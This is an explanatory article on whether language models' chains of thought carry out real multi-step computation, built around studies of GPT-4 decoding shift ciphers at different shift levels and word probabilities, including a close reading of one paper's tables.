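# Does chain-of-thought reflect real multi-step computation or pattern completion? The evidence from cipher tasks

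## Chains of thought, shift ciphers and the question they test

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Since 2022 researchers have known that large models answer more arithmetic, commonsense and symbol-handling questions correctly when they write such steps first, and since 2024 AI companies have trained models to write them routinely. It is much less clear what the steps do. They may carry out a multi-step computation, in which the model uses each intermediate result to get the next until it reaches the answer. Or they may help with pattern completion, in which the model produces whatever best fits the text it saw in training and never works through the steps that the task requires. Several groups of researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by having models decode shift ciphers, in which every letter of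 a word is moved the same number of places along the alphabet.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. To train the model, developers take an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model until it gives a high probability to the token that comes next at each position. Nobody has to label anything by hand because the next token in the text is the right answer, as the machine-learning writer Raschka explains in *next token prediction*. Developers add further rounds of training afterwards, but this first stage takes the longest.

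The model generates text one token at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a stop marker or reaches some other limit. Raschka, in *autoregressive text generation*, points out that the software can't select the next token until the current one exists, which is why long answers take many runs in a row.

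Everything a model writes becomes input for what it writes next, just like the user's question. If it writes "23 - 20 = 3" in a chain of thought, it can use the 3 in later steps. A model that answers at once has no written intermediate results to use, and it also has fewer runs in which to compute the answer.

### From a prompting trick to a trained habit

Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). It was already common to include a few solved examples in a prompt, the text a user gives the model. In one of the paper's examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt also shows that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11.

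Both prompts end with a new question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. In the paper's illustration, the model answers 27 after the ordinary prompt. After the chain-of-thought prompt, the same model writes that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also describes a simpler version, which replaces the solved examples with the instruction "Let's think step by step."

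Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have arrived at its answer, but they left open what computation actually supports the answer.

Reasoning models turned the trick into a habit. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model tries things and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the usual recipe, with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as their case:

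1. The model receives a problem, writes a stretch of intermediate tokens, and puts an answer in a marked place at the end.
2. A separate program checks the answer.
3. The training adjusts the model so that outputs ending in correct answers become more likely and outputs ending in wrong ones less likely.

The problems come from fields where a program can check the answers, chiefly mathematics and code, according to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). The training typically doesn't grade the steps, so a muddled chain that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that the steps are valid.

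A prompted model writes a chain of thought because something in the prompt calls for one. A reasoning model writes one unprompted, usually at much greater length, and the caller can often cap that length, as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts reasoning systems as mainstream since early 2025. Findings about prompted models from 2023 may not hold for these newer systems. OpenAI shows users a summary of o1's chain but hides the original, and by 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the same policy, so outsiders who want to study complete chains mostly have to use other models.

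### Three questions that people run together

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave a short summary of the field in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Writing chains works. The text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model. And a lot of the text can be cut out without harm. These claims are compatible, though they can sound like opposite verdicts on whether models "really reason". The trouble is that "does the chain reflect real computation?" bundles together at least three questions:

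- Does writing the steps cause the gain in accuracy? To find out, one removes or spoils the steps and looks at what happens to the answer.
- Does the procedure work on unfamiliar cases? Here one keeps the steps as they are and changes the task to a version that the model has rarely met.
- Does the text describe what produced the answer? Researchers call this faithfulness. Reading the chain can't settle it, since a false account may read as well as a true one.

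The apple problem shows how a model's answer can depend on its written steps even if those steps only work on familiar problems. Suppose a model answers 9 with its full chain of thought, but 27 if the line "23 - 20 = 3" is deleted. The steps clearly affect its answer. But the same model might fail if the cafeteria counted in base nine, where 3 + 6 makes 10.

A different model could reach the answer 9 before writing anything, using an internal method that works equally well in base nine. It would then write out the steps of the sum anyway, because worked solutions in its training text look like that. Deleting the chain would not change the answer. This model handles unfamiliar cases, but its chain neither causes the answer nor describes how the model reached it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls such a chain a rationalisation, as opposed to a chain that is part of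 the computation.

An intermediate possibility is that the extra tokens help by letting the model do computation that it never writes down. Writing the chain of thought would then improve the model's answers, but the text would not describe the computation responsible for the improvement.

Strong claims about chains of thought can concern either their effect on accuracy or their reliability as accounts of how the model reached its answer, and it matters which. Kambhampati and colleagues, who are among the sharpest critics of calling these tokens "thoughts", treat the gain in accuracy as beyond dispute but reject the idea that a user can read the text as an account of how the solution came about. In 2024, OpenAI hoped to monitor o1's hidden chain for signs of manipulation, provided the chain was faithful and legible. A chain that misdescribes where its answers came from would be bad for that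 purpose, even if it makes them more accurate.

### The shift cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping around from Z to A. The number of places is called the shift level. There are 25 distinct shifts that change the message.

For the arithmetic, number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. Let *p* be the number of the original letter, *c* the number of the coded letter and *k* the shift level. Encoding adds the shift and decoding takes it away:

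c = (p + k) mod 26

p = (c - k) mod 26

The "mod 26" handles the wrap-around: if a result falls below 0, add 26, and if it goes above 25, subtract 26. To decode FDW at shift 3:

- F is 5, and 5 - 3 = 2, which is C.
- D is 3, and 3 - 3 = 0, which is A.
- W is 22, and 22 - 3 = 19, which is T.

The word is CAT. With a larger shift, more letters wrap around the alphabet. Decoding F at shift 13 gives 5 - 13 = -8, and adding 26 gives 18, which is S.

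Going back 25 places on a circle of 26 letters is the same as going forward one. CAT at shift 25 becomes BZS, which can be decoded by moving each letter forward one place, so B becomes C, Z wraps round to A and S becomes T. A decoder that can go either way needs only the smaller of *k* and 26 - *k* moves per letter to undo a shift of *k*. By this measure, shift 25 is as easy as shift 1, and shift 13 is the hardest.

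### Why ordinary mathematics questions are a poor test

A correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't show that a model computed it, because a model can reach the same answer in several ways. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates memorization, where the model reproduces almost token for token a text it has seen, from a looser kind of success based on learned associations and pattern completion. It reserves "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps.

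They illustrate the point with GSM8K, a widely used collection of school-level word problems. If a model has seen 3 questions of one type, solving the 4th may well take some working out. If it has seen 10,000, solving the 10,001st can be closer to repeating a practiced routine, even though that exact question is new. Researchers can guard against memorized answers by changing the names and numbers in a problem, but that helps less when the training text contained thousands of problems with the same structure. Outsiders can rarely check what was in that text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers don't track or disclose whether it included test questions.

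Problems with more steps also tend to be rarer, and their answers may be more unusual. When a model fails on one, the cause could be the number of steps, the rarity of the problem or an unusual answer.

Researchers can build cleaner comparisons from arithmetic. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) pairs the formula (9/5)x + 32 with (7/5)x + 31. Both take one multiplication and one addition, but the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet, while the second has no use. This pair provides only one familiar formula and one unfamiliar one, whereas ciphers provide 25 versions of a single task.

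### What a cipher lets researchers vary

The same rule decodes every shift and every word, so a system that simply follows the rule should do equally well on all of them. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, chose the task because a researcher can vary three properties of the test items separately.

Shift ciphers differ in the number of steps they take, which depends on the shift level, and in how familiar they are. McCoy and colleagues counted shift ciphers in C4, a large collection of web text, and found that three levels were much more common than the rest. Shift 1 is the natural first example in an explanation, Julius Caesar used shift 3, and people on internet forums use shift 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

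| Shift level | Fewest moves per letter | How common in web text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | common |
| 2 | 2 | rare, about 1/60 of rot-13 |
| 3 | 3 | common |
| 12 | 12 | rare, less than 1/100 of rot-13 |
| 13 | 13 | by far the most common |
| 25 | 1 | rare |

Shifts 12 and 13 make the most useful pair because they need almost the same number of moves, but shift 13 (rot-13) is over a hundred times more common. Shifts 1 and 3 are much less informative. They are both common and easy, so success on them fits either explanation. Rot-13 is common but hard, so the two explanations predict different results.

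The remaining factor is output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. At shift 3, FDW decodes to CAT and FTW decodes to CQT. The decoding differs by only one letter, but CAT has a higher output probability because it is a word.

Why should that matter, when the rule allows only one answer? McCoy and colleagues argue from Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

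P(input | output) × P(output)

For a perfect decoder, the first term is zero for every output except the right one, so the second term has no influence. If the model is even slightly uncertain about which output fits the input, several outputs remain possible, and P(output) favours the ones that look like ordinary text. The argument predicts how an imperfect text predictor will behave, whether or not the model calculates the two terms separately.

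Each account of the model's behaviour therefore predicts a different pattern of errors. Exact rule-following gives correct answers at every shift. Pure recall gives high scores at the common shifts and very low scores elsewhere. A bias towards likely text gives better scores on real words than on nonsense. Prabhakar and colleagues add noisy reasoning, in which the model follows the procedure but has some chance of making an error at each step. If that chance is 1 percent per move and any error ruins the word, a seven-letter word at shift 1 takes 7 moves and comes out right about 93 percent of the time. At shift 12 it takes 84 moves and comes out right about 43 percent of the time. A model could easily show a mixture of these patterns.

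Two of the measurements are less certain than they look. C4 is a stand-in for training text that outsiders can't inspect, and training text with more textbooks and fewer forums would contain the shifts in different proportions. The number of steps is also debatable, because a larger shift takes more moves if you recite the alphabet, but any shift takes one subtraction if you use the formula. McCoy and colleagues lean towards treating all 25 shifts as about equally complex, while Prabhakar and colleagues count moves.

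Ciphers also make it easier to check whether a chain is faithful. A chain for FDW normally has one line per letter, and each line is right or wrong independently of the others, so a researcher can put the written letters together and compare them with the model's final word. This independence is also a limitation, because the model doesn't need the C to work out the T. Any computation in which one result feeds the next has to happen within a single letter, and a chain that just writes "W -> T" doesn't show those steps.

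## GPT-4 decoding single words at 25 shift levels

In the first experiments with shift ciphers, the models wrote no intermediate steps. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a hundred ordinary sentences from an online news service, encoded at each of the 25 shift levels. Each prompt included the shift level, one short example with its encoded form, and an instruction to recover the original text. They marked an answer wrong if it had even one wrong letter.

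GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of the sentences at shift 1 and 76 percent at shift 3, but only 2 percent at shift 2. It got about half right at shift 13 and less than 3 percent at every other shift. GPT-3.5 got 21 percent right at shift 13 and none at any other shift. It's hard to think of a decoding procedure that would work at shifts 1 and 3 but fail at 2. Familiarity explains the pattern well, because 1, 3 and 13 are the three shifts that appear unusually often in web text.

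GPT-4 did better at shifts 1 and 3 than at 13, although 13 is by far the most common of the three in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts than that web text. Small shifts may also be easier to decode, which these results can't rule out.

### When the right answer is unlikely text

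McCoy and colleagues then kept the cipher at shift 13 and made the answers stranger. They used three sets of sentences:

- Ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- Grammatical but odd ones: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- The odd ones with their words shuffled: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences and 13 percent of the shuffled ones. The rule for each letter was the same throughout.

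When the researchers changed "own" to "owl" in the first sentence and encoded the result, GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own". It also decoded "otters" as "others". Across a hundred sentences altered in this way, both models wrote the more plausible word more often than the correct one. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would often do the same.

At rare shifts, GPT-4's output was much less related to the input. Its answers were on average about 3 single-character edits away from the correct sentence at shift 13, compared with 68 at shift 10. Some of the answers at shift 10 were famous quotations, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy in place of a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a newspaper. This fits the argument from Bayes' rule, which predicts that a model that extracts little information from the coded text will produce sentences that are likely regardless of the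 input. At shift 2, the output also included words from the instructions, and a "decision" influenced by the political climate became a "decryption" engineered by the programming language.

The effect of familiarity isn't peculiar to ciphers. The same study found it in pairs of tasks that differ very little except in how often people do them:

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
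| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

Sorting numbers is a good control because ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often in web text. GPT-4 scored 82 percent on one and 80 percent on the other.

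McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks are harder for these models than common ones, not that the models can't do them. In a small trial, they also had GPT-4 decode the sentences in writing, one letter at a time, which raised accuracy considerably. The gap between shift 13 and shift 2 shrank and was no longer statistically significant, but the gap between shift 13 and shift 12 remained. Shifts 2 and 12 are both rare, but shift 2 takes far fewer moves along the alphabet. So difficulty seems to matter as well as familiarity once the model writes out its steps, and separating the two takes a larger experiment.

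### Five bins of seven-letter words

Prabhakar and colleagues ran that experiment in 2024. They replaced the sentences with single words, each seven letters long and two tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary, so that differences in length or tokenization could not affect the comparison. To get enough words, they joined three-letter tokens that can begin a word to four-letter tokens that can continue one, which produced some real words and many nonsense ones.

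They then sorted the words by output probability, using the probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigned to each word after the opening *The word is "*. They picked five evenly spaced points on a logarithmic scale and took the 150 words closest to each point. The top bin has words like "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", while the bottom bin has strings like "xcbrouw" and "levjspx".

GPT-4 decoded 100 words from each bin at all 25 shifts, so a prompt tested on the full set has 12,500 items. The prompts differed in what they had the model write. The table shows how each one handles the letter F at shift 13, or the number 5 in the version without letters.

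| Prompt | Name in the paper | What the model writes for each item |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | Standard | nothing, only the final word |
| Letter steps | Text-CoT | f -> s |
| Arithmetic steps | Math-CoT | f -> (5 - 13) mod 26 = 18 -> s |
| Number task | Number-CoT | 5 -> (5 - 13) mod 26 -> 18 |

The arithmetic prompt also lists each letter's position, so the model doesn't have to recall it. The number task uses no letters: the model receives a list of numbers, applies the cipher's formula to each, and outputs the results.

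With letter steps, GPT-4 writes one line per letter whatever the shift, so if it counts along the alphabet, it has to do so internally. There are therefore always seven written steps, but the number of unwritten moves within each line depends on the shift.

The study tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, none of which is a reasoning model like o1. Claude and Llama showed similar trends, and the study analyzes GPT-4 in detail.

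### Four hypotheses and the curves they predict

Prabhakar and colleagues considered four ways a model might decode the words. Each would give a different shape to a plot of accuracy against shift level, from 1 to 25.

**Symbolic reasoning**, or exact rule-following, gives a flat line at 100 percent.

**Memorization** gives a curve that follows the frequency of the shifts in web text, with a tall spike at 13.

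**Probabilistic reasoning**, the lean towards likely text, gives two separate curves, with likely words well above unlikely ones.

Under noisy reasoning, accuracy falls as the number of steps through the alphabet grows. The shift levels at which it falls depend on whether the model always counts backward or counts in whichever direction is shorter.

With an invented error rate of 2 percent per move, the noisy curve for a seven-letter word decoded the shorter way is

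accuracy = 0.98^(7 × min(k, 26 - k))

| Shift | Moves per word, shorter way | Accuracy, shorter way | Accuracy, backward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 87% | 87% |
| 3 | 21 | 65% | 65% |
| 12 | 84 | 18% | 18% |
| 13 | 91 | 16% | 16% |
| 20 | 42 | 43% | 6% |
| 25 | 7 | 87% | 3% |

If the model can shift letters either forward or backward, accuracy falls until a shift of 13 and then rises, whereas if it can only shift them backward, accuracy keeps falling through a shift of 25.

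The four hypotheses can also all be true. The curve would then be a valley with a spike in the middle, and GPT-4 would decode likely words more accurately than unlikely ones at every shift level.

### What GPT-4 scored

Prabhakar and colleagues found that mixture. Without steps, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. With letter-by-letter steps, it averaged 32 percent. Accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12, jumped at 13, and rose again between about 20 and 25. This last rise means that GPT-4 was not simply counting backward.

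GPT-4 was more accurate with the arithmetic steps than with the letter steps, but it was well short of perfect, and its accuracy still spiked at a shift of 13. On the number task it was nearly perfect at every shift. Most of its few failures there were chains it didn't finish within the 200-token limit.

The scores for the top and bottom bins at two shifts show how the factors combine. The noise row uses the invented 2 percent from above, and the other two rows give GPT-4's results with letter steps.

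| | Shift 4 | Shift 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves per letter | 4 | 13 |
| Noise alone, at 2% per move | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4, most likely words | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-4, least likely words | 8% | 26% |

At shift 13, GPT-4 correctly decodes 26 percent of nonsense strings and 70 percent of common words. Neither exact rule-following nor noise explains this gap, since both kinds of input have the same length and need the same moves. GPT-4 is also more accurate at shift 13 than at shift 4 on both kinds, although shift 13 takes over three times as many moves.

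The 26 and the 70 come from the two ends of the scale, and one end consists of strings that nobody would ever need to decode. A person solving the same puzzles would also lean towards "mariner" when the letters were unclear, and would usually be right to. The lean towards likely text is only a fault because this task has an exact answer. (GPT-4's final word also doesn't always match the letters in its own chain, so these scores measure the answers and not the steps.)

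Even GPT-4's worst score here, 8 percent, means that it decoded some words letter by letter, at a shift that web pages seldom mention. A blind guess at seven letters is right about once in 8 billion tries, and a string like "levjspx" is unlikely to occur in training text next to its shift-4 encoding. GPT-4 can't have recalled those answers whole, but it could still have recalled them one letter at a time, which is harder to rule out.

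### The regression, term by term

A curve with a slope, a spike and a gap invites the worry that one factor is doing the work of another. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how several properties together affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome here is whether GPT-4 decoded a word correctly. If *a* is the chance that it did, the equation is

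log(a / (1 - a)) = b0 + b1 × min(k, 26 - k) + b2 × log P(output) + b3 × frequency(k) + b4 × log P(input)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1. Each *b* is fitted to GPT-4's answers and gives the change in the log odds when one property increases by one unit and the others stay fixed.

- **min(k, 26 - k)** is the number of moves per letter by the shorter way. If noise matters, more moves should lower the odds.
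- **log P(output)** is GPT-2's estimate of how likely the correct word is as text. It should matter if GPT-4 leans towards likely answers.
- **frequency(k)** is how often the shift turns up in web text, from the counts by McCoy and colleagues. It should matter if GPT-4 relies on versions of the task it has met.
- **log P(input)** is the same kind of estimate for the coded string. None of the hypotheses needs it. It is there in case GPT-4 handles some kinds of gibberish better than others.

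The number of moves, the output probability and the frequency all had statistically significant effects, with p-values below 10^-15. The input probability was not significant. A later version of the paper adds *k* as its own term, to allow for some decoding that only goes backward, and this term was also significant. The researchers fitted the equation to the 100-word sets and evaluated it on the other 50 words in each bin. The fitted equation reproduces the overall shape of GPT-4's curve but not its exact height at each shift.

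The raw scores are a better guide to the size of the effects than the p-values, because a small effect can have a tiny p-value, especially with thousands of answers to fit.

The evidence for the frequency term is also weaker than its p-value suggests. McCoy and colleagues searched for phrases like "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13" and removed false matches by hand, such as a gene called ROT2. They counted pages that mention a shift, whether or not those pages contain encoded text. Shift 13 has a much higher count than the other shifts, so the frequency term depends heavily on GPT-4's performance at that one level. Shifts 1 and 3 can't add much evidence because they are easy as well as common.

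The term for the number of moves tests only whether accuracy falls as the moves increase. It doesn't test the noise model's more specific prediction that each extra move per letter multiplies accuracy by the same fraction (0.98^7, or about 0.87, in the invented example). Any account on which distant letters are harder than near ones would also predict a significant result here.

### Going the wrong way round

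GPT-4's chains show how far it moved each letter. The line "W -> Q", for example, is a move back of six places, which is an error if the prompt named a different shift. Prabhakar and colleagues compared these moves with the prompt's shift for shifts 20 to 23 and found that they clustered around the correct shift *k* and its complement, 26 - *k*.

At shift 20, CAT becomes WUN. Moving W back 20 places or forward 6 correctly gives C, but a model that moves it back 6 gets Q. This mistake is quite different from landing a place or two away from the target. It suggests that GPT-4 does use the shorter route, and that some of its seemingly random errors come from moving in the wrong direction.

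Shifting in the wrong direction does no harm at shift 13, because thirteen places back and thirteen places forward lead to the same letter. This gives rot-13 an advantage unrelated to how often it appears on the internet. If GPT-4 went the wrong way on one letter in ten, independently, it would get about half of all seven-letter words wrong at shift 12 and none at shift 13. This could explain some of the spike at shift 13.

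Confusion about the direction of the shift probably doesn't explain the whole spike at 13. When GPT-4 answered without writing steps, it could decode shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2, and there is no reason it should confuse directions only at 2. Familiarity clearly matters in that setting, and it would be odd if it stopped mattering once the model wrote out its steps. But direction confusion may explain part of the spike, so its height isn't a clean measure of memorization.

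The effect of temperature is further evidence of noise. Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the top-scoring one. A system that followed the rule exactly would put all of its probability on the correct letter, and temperature would make no difference. Prabhakar and colleagues report that GPT-4 did better at low temperature, so it must have been giving some probability to wrong letters. It still made many errors at temperature 0, where the software always picks the top-scoring token. Those errors must come from the computation that produces the scores.

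### Does a slope show reasoning?

Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's performance reflects memorization together with "a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning". The evidence for "genuine" is largely the downward slope in accuracy, and a sceptic can reply that doing better at shift 5 than at shift 10 is weak evidence of reasoning, since nearly any system does worse as a task gets harder. GPT-4 might have a stock of small rules, such as which letter comes after which, and be able to combine only a few of them before making errors. Its accuracy would then slope downward even without a general method.

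GPT-4 does much better on some rare shifts than on others, and the ones it does better on take fewer moves. If it had only shallow habits picked up from training text, it should do best on the common shifts and about equally badly on the rest. The clearest evidence against that explanation is shift 2. GPT-4 decoded 2 percent of whole sentences at shift 2 when it wrote no steps. When it wrote out steps to decode single words, shift 2 was among its four best levels, along with 1, 3 and 13. The two experiments used different items, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but familiarity alone doesn't explain such a large improvement at shift 2.

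This seems right to me as an answer to the claim that GPT-4 only recalls common versions of the task.

The evidence is weaker against the suggestion that GPT-4 combines small rules, but that suggestion may be compatible with multi-step reasoning. If a model gets from F to C by way of E and D, using each letter to find the next, it is carrying out a multi-step computation, however simple the rules are. If it can only keep this up for a few steps, its behavior fits the description of noisy reasoning. The disagreement is then mostly about whether such a process should be called "reasoning".

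A more serious rival explanation is pattern completion at the level of single letters. GPT-4 may have learned which letters lie a given distance apart, as a person knows that 7 × 8 is 56 without adding, and recall them without stepping through the letters in between. Letters that are close in the alphabet also tend to appear together in text, such as lists, labels and recitations of the alphabet, so the model would have learned near pairs better than distant ones. Its accuracy would then fall with distance, producing the same valley, even though it made only one recall per letter. It might also confuse directions if it had learned that C and F are three apart but not reliably which comes first.

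Some of the high shifts are also more familiar than their counts suggest. Decoding at shift 25 is the same operation as encoding at shift 1, and decoding at shift 23 is the same as encoding with Caesar's shift of 3. A web page that explains how to encode with either of these common ciphers therefore also gives the model some practice at decoding the corresponding rare one. Shifts 22 and 24 have little or none of this advantage, so they are a better test of whether GPT-4 can decode a rare shift because the shift is easy.

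Accuracy scores can't show whether GPT-4 decodes each letter by counting or by recall, but they do support the more modest claim that it can combine seven separately decoded letters into an answer it couldn't otherwise produce. GPT-4 couldn't decode most of the test words in one go, but writing the letters down let it decode about a third of those, including some at rare shifts.

### Is the number task the same task?

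Prabhakar and colleagues rely heavily on GPT-4's near-perfect score on the number task, which they take to show that it has the core abilities shift ciphers require. They argue that if writing steps made the model reason symbolically, it would be perfect on letters too. Since it isn't, they conclude that its reasoning with letters can't be purely symbolic.

To a mathematician the two tasks are identical, because one turns into the other when you replace A with 0, B with 1 and so on. For a language model they differ in several ways that could matter:

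- The number prompt gives the formula, and the model writes out the subtraction on every line. With letter steps it writes only "f -> s", and the work of getting from one letter to the other stays hidden.
- A list such as 18, 19, 0, 24 has no likelier neighbour. The string CQT has one in CAT, so a lean towards likely text can spoil a word but has little to act on in a list of numbers.
- The letter task requires knowledge of the alphabet, including the position of each letter, and the number task doesn't.

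Trouble with spelling is another possible cause of the errors, since the model reads tokens rather than letters, but it is unlikely to explain many of them. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 common words, it got 999 right (it spelled "backend" with an E in place of the A). Coded strings are not ordinary words, but Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4 also rarely made mistakes when copying letters from the coded text.

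The letter steps and the number task differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't fully support the conclusion. GPT-4's subtraction could be perfectly systematic, and it could still fail on letters because it never uses subtraction there. The number task shows that GPT-4 can apply a formula when given one.

The arithmetic prompt is a fairer comparison. It gives the position of each letter and has the model write out the same formula as in the number task, so GPT-4 doesn't need to know the alphabet or count along it. Subtracting 13 is no easier than subtracting 12. A system that did the written calculation and then looked up the letter would do equally well at every shift, but GPT-4's accuracy still peaked at 13.

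GPT-4 also confused *k* with 26 - *k* under the arithmetic prompt, where this means adding the shift instead of subtracting it. For F at shift 20, the correct calculation is 5 - 20 = -15, which wraps around to 11, or L. Adding gives 25, or Z. At shift 13 both calculations give 18, so the mistake is again harmless there and may account for part of the peak. But GPT-4 did not make this mistake to any noticeable extent on the number task, which used the same formula and left out only the letters.

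## Chains that spell one word and answers that give another

After GPT-4 has decoded the letters in seven lines of steps, it only has to put them together, but its final word often differs from the one those letters spell.

Prabhakar and colleagues explain this with a four-letter example. Suppose the lines of a chain give S, T, A and Z. These spell STAZ, but a model biased towards likely text may answer STAY. At shift 4, STAY is encoded as WXEC and STAZ as WXED. The change therefore corrects the answer if the input was WXEC, because the chain got the last letter wrong, but introduces an error if the input was WXED, because every line was right.

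### Four hundred chains and their answers

Prabhakar and colleagues counted how often a wrong chain was followed by a correct answer, and how often a correct chain was followed by a wrong one, at shifts 4 and 13. They used the 100 test words from the most likely bin and the 100 from the least likely. A chain counts as correct only if its letters spell the correct word.

| Words and shift | Chain right, answer right | Chain right, answer wrong | Chain wrong, answer right | Chain wrong, answer wrong |
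|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, shift 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Likely, shift 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Unlikely, shift 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Unlikely, shift 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

The paper's text says that wrong chains for likely words led to right answers 34 and 55 percent "of the time". Those are shares of all 100 words. As shares of the wrong chains, the numbers are higher:

| Words and shift | Chains right | Answers right | Answer right after a right chain | Answer right after a wrong chain |
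|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, shift 4 | 26% | 53% | 73% (19 of 26) | 46% (34 of 74) |
| Likely, shift 13 | 16% | 70% | 94% (15 of 16) | 65% (55 of 84) |
| Unlikely, shift 4 | 21% | 8% | 33% (7 of 21) | 1% (1 of 79) |
| Unlikely, shift 13 | 16% | 26% | 44% (7 of 16) | 23% (19 of 84) |

GPT-4 got 70 likely words right at shift 13, and 55 of those answers followed a chain that spelled something else. Someone who read those chains as an account of how GPT-4 found the word would be misled more often than not. For unlikely words at shift 4, a wrong chain was almost always fatal, and GPT-4 also spoiled 14 of its 21 right chains. (There are only 16 to 26 right chains in each row, so the rates for them are rough.)

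The chains scored only 5 points higher for likely words than for unlikely ones at shift 4, and no higher at shift 13, while the answers scored about 45 points higher at both shifts. So GPT-4's bias towards likely text seems to affect almost only the last line, where it turns seven letters into a word.

The advantage of shift 13 also appears only in the answers. The chains were right slightly less often at shift 13 than at shift 4. Noisy reasoning would cause a drop, but a much larger one. If 26 percent of chains are right after the 28 moves of shift 4, and every move is equally likely to go wrong, only about 1 percent should be right after the 91 moves of shift 13, but 16 percent of GPT-4's were. Either familiarity with shift 13 helps with single letters too, or the errors don't build up move by move.

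### A graph that contradicts the table

All of this assumes that the table is labelled correctly, and there is a reason to doubt that. The same paper has a graph comparing GPT-4's answers with its joined letters at all 25 shifts. Prabhakar and colleagues write that overall accuracy in the graph is "generally lower" than the accuracy of the joined letters, and that the drop is larger for unlikely words. But in the table, the answers are more accurate than the joined letters in three of the four conditions, and less accurate only for unlikely words at shift 4.

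The first version of the paper doesn't resolve this. In it, Prabhakar and colleagues print the same counts, in columns clearly headed "Final Answer", and make the same claim about the graph. On their poster, they say that individual chain steps are "usually correct" and point to the graph's lines for the joined letters.

Someone may have swapped the labels for right and wrong chains. Swapping them back would make 74 to 84 percent of the chains right. The answers would then be less accurate than the chains in all four conditions, by 14 and 21 points for likely words and by 58 and 71 points for unlikely ones. This matches the paper's description of the graph.

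But the swap would mean that GPT-4 did worse after right chains than after wrong ones in every condition. For unlikely words at shift 4, it would have answered correctly after 1 of 79 right chains and 7 of 21 wrong ones. It's very hard to see how a wrong chain could help a model write "levjspx" when a right chain almost always prevents it.

Swapping the chain and the answer doesn't work either. Likely words would then have no advantage at shift 13, but the paper's main result is that they raise accuracy there from 26 to 70 percent.

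The graph might instead show how many *single letters* were right. If GPT-4 gets 80 percent of letters right and its errors are independent, about 21 percent of seven-letter chains would be right, which is close to the table's figure. The poster's "usually correct" would then also be true. But the graph's legend labels this line "step_concat", meaning joined steps, and the paper's text describes it the same way.

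The paper also reports that GPT-4's accuracy at shift 13 is 30 percent when the temperature is 0. This is hard to reconcile with its average of 32 percent over all shifts, because shift 13 is supposed to be the peak. The temperature test may have used different words. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) say in their online code repository, *deciphering cot*, that it contains all the model outputs, so a recount could settle these questions.

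Some of the findings hold whichever way the chains are labelled. The totals for the final answers don't depend on the labels, and they match the paper's headline result. GPT-4's answers conflict with its chains in every condition. Its chains are also about equally accurate for likely and unlikely words, since swapping the labels only changes 16 and 16 to 84 and 84.

The rescue counts, such as 55 of 84, are less certain. The printed labels are more believable than the swapped ones, but anyone who quotes these counts should mention the conflict with the graph.

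### A second route to the answer

If the printed labels are right, GPT-4 can reach a right answer after writing a wrong chain. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at shift 13 it has two paths to the answer. It can use the letters it has just written, or it can go straight from the coded word to the answer, because it has memorized so much about rot-13. It may combine both when it writes the final word. At shift 4 it may have only the chain, so it has no other path when the chain is wrong.

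Independent evidence supports part of this. Without writing any steps, GPT-4 decoded about half of ordinary sentences at shift 13 and almost none at rare shifts. So it has some ability to decode directly at shift 13, but little or no such ability at shift 4.

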